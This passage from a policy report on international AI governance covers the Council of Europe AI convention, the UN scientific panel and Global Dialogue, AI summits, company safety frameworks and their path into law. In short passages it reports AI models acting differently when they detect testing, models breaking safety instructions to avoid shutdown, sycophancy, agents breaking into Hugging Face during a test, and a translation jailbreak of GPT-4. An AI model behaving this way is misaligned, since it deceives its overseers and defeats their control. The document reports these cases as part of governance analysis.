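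According to Hoxtell, however, American officials wanted the convention to cover national security, so that governments that abuse human rights could not join and then excuse themselves on security grounds. The United States gave way when EU countries insisted on keeping security matters under their own control, so it is not responsible for all the gaps in the text.

The Commission could accept a looser text without losing much because the AI Act already applied to companies selling in the EU. More countries might also join the convention over time. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention began as a mainly European treaty and later spread well beyond Europe, and the United States ratified it five years after signing. A signature can therefore be useful even if the government that signs does not intend to ratify.

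Critics thought the treaty conceded too much on private companies. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover them. When it reviewed the draft, it regretted that public and private bodies were not covered "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Campaign groups argued that most of the risks came from the private sector.

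Hoxtell judges the treaty on its robustness, effectiveness and democratic quality, based on seven interviews with negotiators and other participants. He rates it highest on robustness. Its principles do not refer to particular technologies, so new models should not make them obsolete, and governments can fit them into different legal systems. But political support for binding rules has weakened since the negotiations, and the Council of Europe has had less money since it expelled Russia in 2022.

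He expects the exemptions and uneven national laws to limit what the treaty achieves. He sometimes writes as if the treaty excluded private companies altogether, which overstates the gap, since every party must address them in some way. But his account of the companies' behaviour supports his broader point. He reports that their representatives attended far fewer sessions after the July 2023 draft, having realized that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. This suggests a shallow agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, because companies that expected costly rules would have kept lobbying.

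The convention's record on democratic legitimacy is mixed. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. China, India and Russia were absent, and few countries from the global South participated. China could join later only if invited, with the consent of every party.

The four governments that pressed for flexibility on companies signed the convention, but none had ratified it by October 2026, so it does not yet bind them. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement also softened its text to suit the United States, which then left the agreement twice. But a stricter AI convention might have lost Britain, Canada and Japan as well, and those three could still ratify even if the United States does not.

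### From a recommendation to a lab

If the conference wanted the convention to cover models that a company uses internally before release, it could recommend that parties treat such models as "made available for use". Several others would have to act on that recommendation before it changed what a lab does.

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| 1. The convention enters into force | Too few ratifications |
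| 2. A government with power over the lab joins | The United States may never ratify, and China has not signed |
| 3. The conference adopts the recommendation | Its future rules may let one party block it |
| 4. The government turns it into a duty for companies | The recommendation does not bind, and voluntary measures may be enough |
| 5. A national regulator checks the lab | It may lack legal powers, experts or access to the model |
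| 6. The government reports, and others ask what changed | No review procedure exists yet |

The immediate obstacle is getting enough ratifications for the convention to enter into force, though Hoxtell thinks it probably will. A lab's home government staying out is less of a barrier than it looks, because labs sell their models in many countries and other governments can set conditions for their own markets. Britain has signed the convention, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

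The chain is weakest at the fourth step. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Most of these governments have shown interest in the subject but have not compelled the companies to act. A non-binding recommendation under a treaty that accepts voluntary measures gives them little reason to go further.

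The whole chain could work in the EU, because the AI Act already gives regulators power over the labs. But the EU's own legislature passed that law, so crediting the convention with its results would be a clear case of the selection effect. The convention might add something if the EU later wanted to weaken the law. The EU has formally declared that it meets its duties under the convention regarding companies through the AI Act, so it would have to explain to the other parties what it was doing instead, although it could amend the declaration.

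Courts offer a way around the fourth step. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against all 46 member states, and its judges could use the AI convention to decide what protection people are entitled to when AI affects their rights. Dutch judges used climate conference decisions in a similar way in the Urgenda case. The Court would need a case brought by someone whose rights a government had failed to protect. Such a case is easier to imagine for a biased benefits system than for a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone. A judgment would bind only the government, which would still have to regulate the lab.

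## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The UN's two AI bodies were created by a resolution instead of a treaty. They require almost nothing of governments, but they could start work without waiting for any to ratify. Both were active by July 2026, when the Council of Europe's convention still needed four more ratifications. The UN bodies also include China, India and most of the developing world, which had little or no part in drafting that convention.

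### What resolution 79/325 created and withheld

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its records show that it adopted the resolution, 79/325, without a vote. A year earlier, governments had agreed to set up both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
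|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, appointed for three years | All UN member states, plus companies, researchers and campaigners |
| Work | Summarizes existing research | Meets for up to two days a year |
| Result | A yearly report and occasional short briefs | A summary by two co-chairs |
| Powers it lacks | To recommend policies or demand data from companies | To adopt commitments or review what governments have done |

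A co-chairs' summary is an account of a meeting by the two diplomats who led it. No delegation can veto a sentence in it, so the Dialogue avoids the overnight bargaining that weakened the mandate on autonomous weapons. But governments don't adopt the summary, so nobody can later hold them to it as something they agreed to. Dutch judges could do that with the climate conference's decisions because governments had adopted them.

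The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. The panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, though it can still assess the danger from criminals and terrorists. Neither body received new money. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations.

### Choosing the 40 experts

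Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a limited say in how the panel operated. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General held an open call and proposed 40 experts, and the Assembly appointed them.

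The panel's 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China have two each, the same as Germany. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

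The Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

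The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing links to Russian state institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

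### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. It covers seven fields, including AI science, the economy, human rights, child safety and governance. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The main finding about frontier AI from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

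Tests of AI models have become less reliable. A model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In laboratory experiments, some models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

Governments also depend on the companies for much of what they know. The law requires some disclosures, but otherwise government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. Developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, and no standard outside check exists. The panel wrote that, as a result, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

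Its main example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at finding flaws in software. Within weeks, advanced models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The same ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. The developers themselves decided to limit access to the models.

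Few countries have direct control over decisions about frontier AI development. The United States hosts 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosts 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable new models in 2025.

### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but may get it too late for those decisions to matter.

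The panel lists the risk that AI will help amateurs make dangerous pathogens among those that scientists still understand poorly. Suppose a company wants to release a model for anyone to download, and researchers need a year to establish whether it gives such help. If the government allows the release and the researchers find that the model does help, nobody can recall the copies. If the government blocks the release and they find no such effect, people have needlessly lost a useful model.

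A yearly report can reduce the delay only slightly, because the panel has to wait for other people to finish their studies before it can summarize them and spread the evidence. The panel accepts that any snapshot will need revising because the field moves so fast. It plans short briefs between its annual reports, but the first subjects it has named include the environment, child safety and governance instruments, not the testing of frontier models.

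The panel calls the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable". It points to harder tests that change over time, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. A government that has to act early could use monitoring to correct a mistaken rule sooner. But monitoring works poorly for downloadable models, whose developers can't see how people use them.

### The International AI Safety Report

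The term "evidence dilemma" came from the *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier project whose 2026 edition the UN panel cites. Governments agreed to the project at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Bengio chairs this report too, and the British government provides its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

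| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | Agreement at a summit of about 30 governments |
| Subject | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed | About 100 experts working under the chair |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
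| Final say on the text | The panel | The chair and the writers |
| American position | Voted against the appointments | Did not back the 2026 edition |

Governments do not approve the text of either report line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. This makes the reports quicker to write and harder for governments to weaken. It also leaves governments free to ignore the findings, since they never accepted them.

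The safety report has some documented influence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, trace part of California's SB 53 to it. This law requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. According to Tanner and colleagues, the reporting rules cover four categories of risk and draw on both the international report and California's own expert report. This is a case of hardening, and the law binds several of the world's leading AI companies.

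The international report's contribution is less clear. In 2024, before its first full edition appeared, California's legislature had already passed a bill that required incident reporting, but the governor vetoed it. The report may therefore have influenced the details of SB 53 more than the decision to require reporting.

Tanner and colleagues also summarize a closed discussion in July 2026 in which participants said the report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report may have influenced how both leading AI countries classify risks, but the speakers are anonymous, and the categories are broad enough that Chinese officials could have arrived at them independently.

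### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue.

They organized the agenda around AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Safety was thus one of four themes. Afterwards, the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

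| Area | What the co-chairs heard | Connection to frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity | A general reference to risks |
| Divides | Poorer countries need investment in computing power, data and skills | None |
| Rights | Developers and governments must consider human rights and protect children throughout a system's life | Indirect |
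| Cooperation | No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to meet | Indirect, through compatible rules |

None of the four deals with the testing or control of frontier models, although participants had raised the subject. According to a United Nations transcript, a session co-chair recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

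The difference reflects what governments wanted. The co-chairs had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the preceding six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. That priority is understandable for a country with few chips and no frontier lab, which can use the UN to ask for computing power and training but has little chance of changing how a company in California tests its models.

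China's position matched this majority's. In February, its representative had asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its ambassador spoke in Geneva about closing the gap between countries. Later in the month of the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, so China is also building an alternative to the UN's bodies.

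The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, refer to the country's "absence", but Tanner and colleagues describe its participation as working-level. Either way, US involvement was limited. Around the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, the United States did not take part in the launch, but Microsoft and Meta did.

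### Who should act, and on whose evidence

Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, argue that researchers and campaigners documented most of the harms on the agenda long ago. In their view, the UN's problem is that it lacks the authority to turn discussion into obligations. They also complain that neither the panel nor the Dialogue clearly identifies which companies and governments are responsible.

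The writer and AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio finds the same fault in the panel's language. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he objects to the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. Companies trained the chatbots in ways that encouraged flattery and then chose to release them.

The panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm from AI-driven persuasion, and it discusses Anthropic's model by name. But it does not tell any company what to do, and its mandate would not allow it to. A human rights committee can question a government about a specific law, and campaigners in that country can then demand an answer. The Dialogue does not question individual governments or labs in this way, so campaigners have less to press them with.

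Other critics doubt the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel named them but published neither the amounts nor any conditions. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the public has not seen individual declarations. These declarations matter because some members have close ties to the industry. Jian Wang, for example, founded the cloud computing business of Alibaba, a Chinese company that develops AI models.

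Tucker and colleagues also say that the panel smoothed over disagreements among its members, though its mandate is to record them. They want the panel to publish its methods, minority views and members' interests, which is close to what Britain requested in February. They add that the panel criticizes companies for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies. The panel may have little choice, since outsiders can't examine most frontier models in depth, but it could state more clearly which findings come from developers.

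The critics have a weaker case when they question whether governments filter the panel's text. The resolution contains no approval step, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory group that proposed creating the panel, so the dispute is partly among supporters of the idea who disagree about how to carry it out.

### The case for starting small

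One argument for the two bodies is the UN's universal membership. Camelli and de Mooij, researchers at New York University, argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that smaller groups can move faster on technical standards, but only the UN brings together every government. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major international discussions of AI. Universal membership does little to restrain a lab in a country that rejects the process, but it could help the other governments agree on what to require before they buy or allow the lab's models.

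A shared evidence base is most valuable to governments without their own experts. Britain, which has an institute that tests frontier models, learns little from a summary of published research. A ministry without such staff can use the panel's report to question a supplier's claims. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) defends the report on these grounds as a pragmatic start.

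The bodies' weakness also made them easy to create. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in 2025, and it would have been unlikely to do so if the panel could inspect American companies. The panel's co-chairs told reporters that they had left out policy recommendations because these would politicize its evidence. If governments trust the panel more as a result, it may have more influence later.

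So far this patience has produced few visible results. Tanner and colleagues, Aneja and Gupta, and five civil society coalitions (in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026) all assessed the Dialogue within six weeks of the meeting. None names a government or company that made a decision because of the Dialogue or the panel's report. Six weeks was too soon to expect new laws, but a company can change a safety framework within weeks.

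It will also be hard to tell whether the panel or the Dialogue influenced later decisions. In the same month as the Dialogue, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. A government that tightens its rules on testing may be reacting to that incident. The evidence for the panel's influence would be stronger if the new rules adopted its categories or cited its findings.

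### What New York could produce

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij propose that the two meetings produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. One annex would create a common evaluation framework for frontier models, with shared risk categories, minimum transparency rules, and thresholds above which companies must disclose information. The panel and national regulators would develop this evaluation framework together.

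At present, one company may test whether its model helps a beginner plan a cyberattack, while a competitor tests only whether its model can answer exam questions about security. Both can report that their model is safe, but a regulator can't compare the results. Under a common framework, both would run the same kind of test and report the results in the same form, though someone would still need access to the models to check them.

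The idea has support from people who disagree about much else. The Fudan article calls for independent testing and common channels for reporting incidents, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed. The civil society coalitions also want standard benchmarks, but based on human rights law instead of the companies' own measures. Aneja and Gupta would go further by making disclosure compulsory and setting enforceable limits on companies.

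The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate such a framework. But the resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second meeting to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This would be the first text from the process that governments themselves had accepted. It would also give them a reason to argue over the wording. The resolution does not specify what happens if they fail to agree.

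Any common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Governments may decide at that review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The experts' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution schedules no Dialogue after the one in New York.

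## AI summits and the voluntary commitments of AI companies

The AI summits have even less formal basis than the UN's bodies. No treaty or resolution requires them, and they continue only because governments keep volunteering to host the next one. Yet the summits have obtained written promises from the companies that build frontier AI, and the UN has not.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

| Summit | Main subject | Main results | United States |
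|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | A declaration, and the project that became the International AI Safety Report | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusion | Company promises to publish safety frameworks | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and "action" | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign |
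| New Delhi, February 2026 | Adoption and development | A declaration, and company promises on usage data and languages | Signed |

The first summit, at Bletchley, was a closed meeting about the dangers of AI. The fourth, in New Delhi, drew 300,000 people and was more of a trade show than a policy conference, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account by researchers who attended. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes a shift in focus, from existential risk at the first summit to the "real-world impact" of AI at the fourth. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

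The change partly reflects who took part. Ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), while about ninety countries and organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Many of the governments in New Delhi, like those at the UN's Global Dialogue, worry more about being shut out of the technology than about its most extreme risks.

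The summits have no permanent secretariat or fixed membership, and governments do not report to them. Each host sets the agenda, so the next host can drop unfinished work. In Seoul, governments announced that they would work on proposals about severe risks for discussion before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement contained no agreed risk thresholds. By contrast, when the climate conference in Antalya did not finish its work on pledges, governments carried the items over to the next session.

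The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement, and Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" there. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The two positions are compatible because the declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks and is mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

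Brookings sees the US endorsement of the declaration as a possible sign that Washington will accept soft forms of cooperation. But it may show only that the declaration required no concessions from the United States. American officials had come to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models, and a declaration favouring wide adoption of AI suits that aim.

Some technical cooperation has continued despite the summits' change of focus. The American AI safety institute created after the Bletchley summit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes an international network of such institutes.

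### Two sets of company promises

Sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that defined thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and explained how it would keep risks below them. According to the UK government, in the most extreme case companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

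A company might decide, for example, that its model must not give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. It would test for that ability and add safeguards if the model came close to having it. If the safeguards failed, the company would have to withhold the model, even if a competitor was about to release a similar one.

The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 are much easier to keep. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Indian firms such as Sarvam among the signatories. The companies agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated data on how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* adds that governments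 are meant to use this evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also agreed to strengthen their testing across languages and cultural settings.

The first of these promises covers information that companies had already begun to share, so it required less change than a pledge to disclose incidents would have. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that works with the industry, reviewed 13 model providers in 2026. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the group's finding that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

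The commitment on languages is also relevant to safety. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer many harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could miss this weakness. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment as the result of years of research and advocacy, but note that it is not binding.

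Still, between Seoul and New Delhi, governments moved to a different subject and never asked companies to go beyond their Seoul commitments. The later promises contain no risk threshold and no circumstance in which a company must hold back a model. Governments did not cancel the Seoul commitments or replace them with weaker ones on the same subject.

### Who published a safety framework

METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that readers can use to check whether each company has kept its Seoul promise.

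| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published between Seoul and March 2025 | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (for AI that runs on devices) |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

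By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had kept the basic promise to publish a framework. Three already had frameworks when they signed, so the commitments can have prompted at most nine. Most of those nine were published in the days around the Paris summit. Upcoming EU legal duties for model developers gave some companies another reason to write a framework, but the summit deadline better explains the timing.

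The effect stopped when the deadline passed. In December 2025, METR listed the same twelve companies with published frameworks and the same six without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that those six included all three Chinese signatories. In the summer of 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The summit met once and then changed its subject, so it provided no way to ask the two companies why.

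### What the frameworks and the scorecards show

A company can keep the Seoul promise with a very vague document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It looked for two linked measurements, one of how dangerous a model has become and one of how well the safeguards must work at that level of danger. For instance, a company could write that if a model lets beginners complete a certain laboratory task, its filters must block a stated share of requests for help with that task before the model is released.

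Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have closed much of the gap without inventing new methods. The gap was widest on governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not document having a senior executive responsible for risk.

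The standard is demanding for such a young industry. Stelling and colleagues worked at the risk-management group SaferAI and based the standard on an approach that SaferAI researchers had helped develop. They also scored what companies wrote rather than what they did. But their finding that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development is hard to dismiss. Such wording makes it difficult for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment.

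The newest broad comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June and a survey that five companies answered.

| Company | Seoul promise | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
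|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, published | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed, published | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, published | C | C | C |
| Meta | Signed, published | C- | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed, not published | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Signed, published | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Signed, not published | F | Not graded | F |

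Readers can infer little about a company from its signature on the voluntary commitments alone. Mistral, which signed, finished last in the index, somewhat below Alibaba, which did not. Companies that published frameworks mostly have higher grades, partly because the index rewards publication. Only Meta improved on its previous overall grade, and four companies' grades fell.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. His claim is plausible, since more companies now answer the survey, but he has an interest in making it.

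Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked an older set of promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. The team divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 and scored every company on every question. They agreed on about 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

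The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and eleven scored zero.

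Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking partly because those that made no audio or images passed automatically. A company may score low on security because it keeps its precautions secret, which can be sensible. The study has no baseline, so it cannot rule out a selection effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed as a result.

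### The G7's reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process comes closer to a review mechanism. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, began collecting reports on how companies follow it. Companies answer standard questions, such as how they identify risks, test models, secure them and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

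The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filed, but Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. The three Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute grades did not file either, which the institute attributes to their being based outside the G7. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that Amazon filed a 23-page report and the Japanese firm Abeja a 10-page one.

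According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that an organization comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organization itself attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD can remove an organization from the public list if its conduct does not match its report, but because the OECD does not routinely check for this, someone else would have to discover the mismatch.

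Bogen and colleagues found that companies benefited internally from preparing reports, even unchecked ones, much as governments can when they report to a treaty body. But the flexible questions that let very different organizations take part also made their answers hard to compare. Two labs could both report that they test for biological risks without revealing that one ran a long laboratory trial and the other a short quiz.

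The second version, launched in May 2026, has a simpler form and separate questions for companies that build models and those that use them. More than 50 organizations promised to file, according to the OECD (2026), including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the launch list, although they can file at any time. Broad participation may spread good habits, but it does little to bring scrutiny to the few companies whose models carry the greatest risks.

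### From company policy to law

Safety frameworks have followed an unusually clear path towards binding law. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The Seoul summit then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. By the end of 2025, the EU, California and New York had all included such frameworks in their rules.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
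|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Give one to the EU's AI Office | Publish one that also covers internal use of models | Publish one |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | No rule | Shorter deadlines for graver incidents | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Legal force | None | A voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Binding | Binding |

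The EU code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show how it does so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral may therefore have to give regulators the kind of document it never published for the summit.

California went further with SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law can also cover conduct that voluntary commitments have missed. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but California law now requires it to report some of them.

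These duties are narrower than they sound, because the two state laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events. The first two are the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, which count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model using deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside all four.

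How much of this began at the summit is less certain. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. But a California bill introduced three months before the Seoul summit, and vetoed later in 2024, would already have required developers to write a safety protocol. Lawmakers could therefore have copied the idea directly from companies. The summit probably made the idea look normal. By the time legislators acted, a dozen companies in several countries had frameworks, so it was harder for the industry to argue that writing one was impractical.

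The laws have since had an effect too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the laws mostly let companies choose their own thresholds, and a company that faces a fine for breaking its framework also has a reason to promise less in it.

### The retreat from promises to pause

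On 24 February 2026, five days after companies signed the New Delhi commitments, Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the hardest measures are now in the second group.

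Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study was inconclusive, and better models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and federal action on safety had been slow. Third, some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

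Competition was also part of the reasoning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

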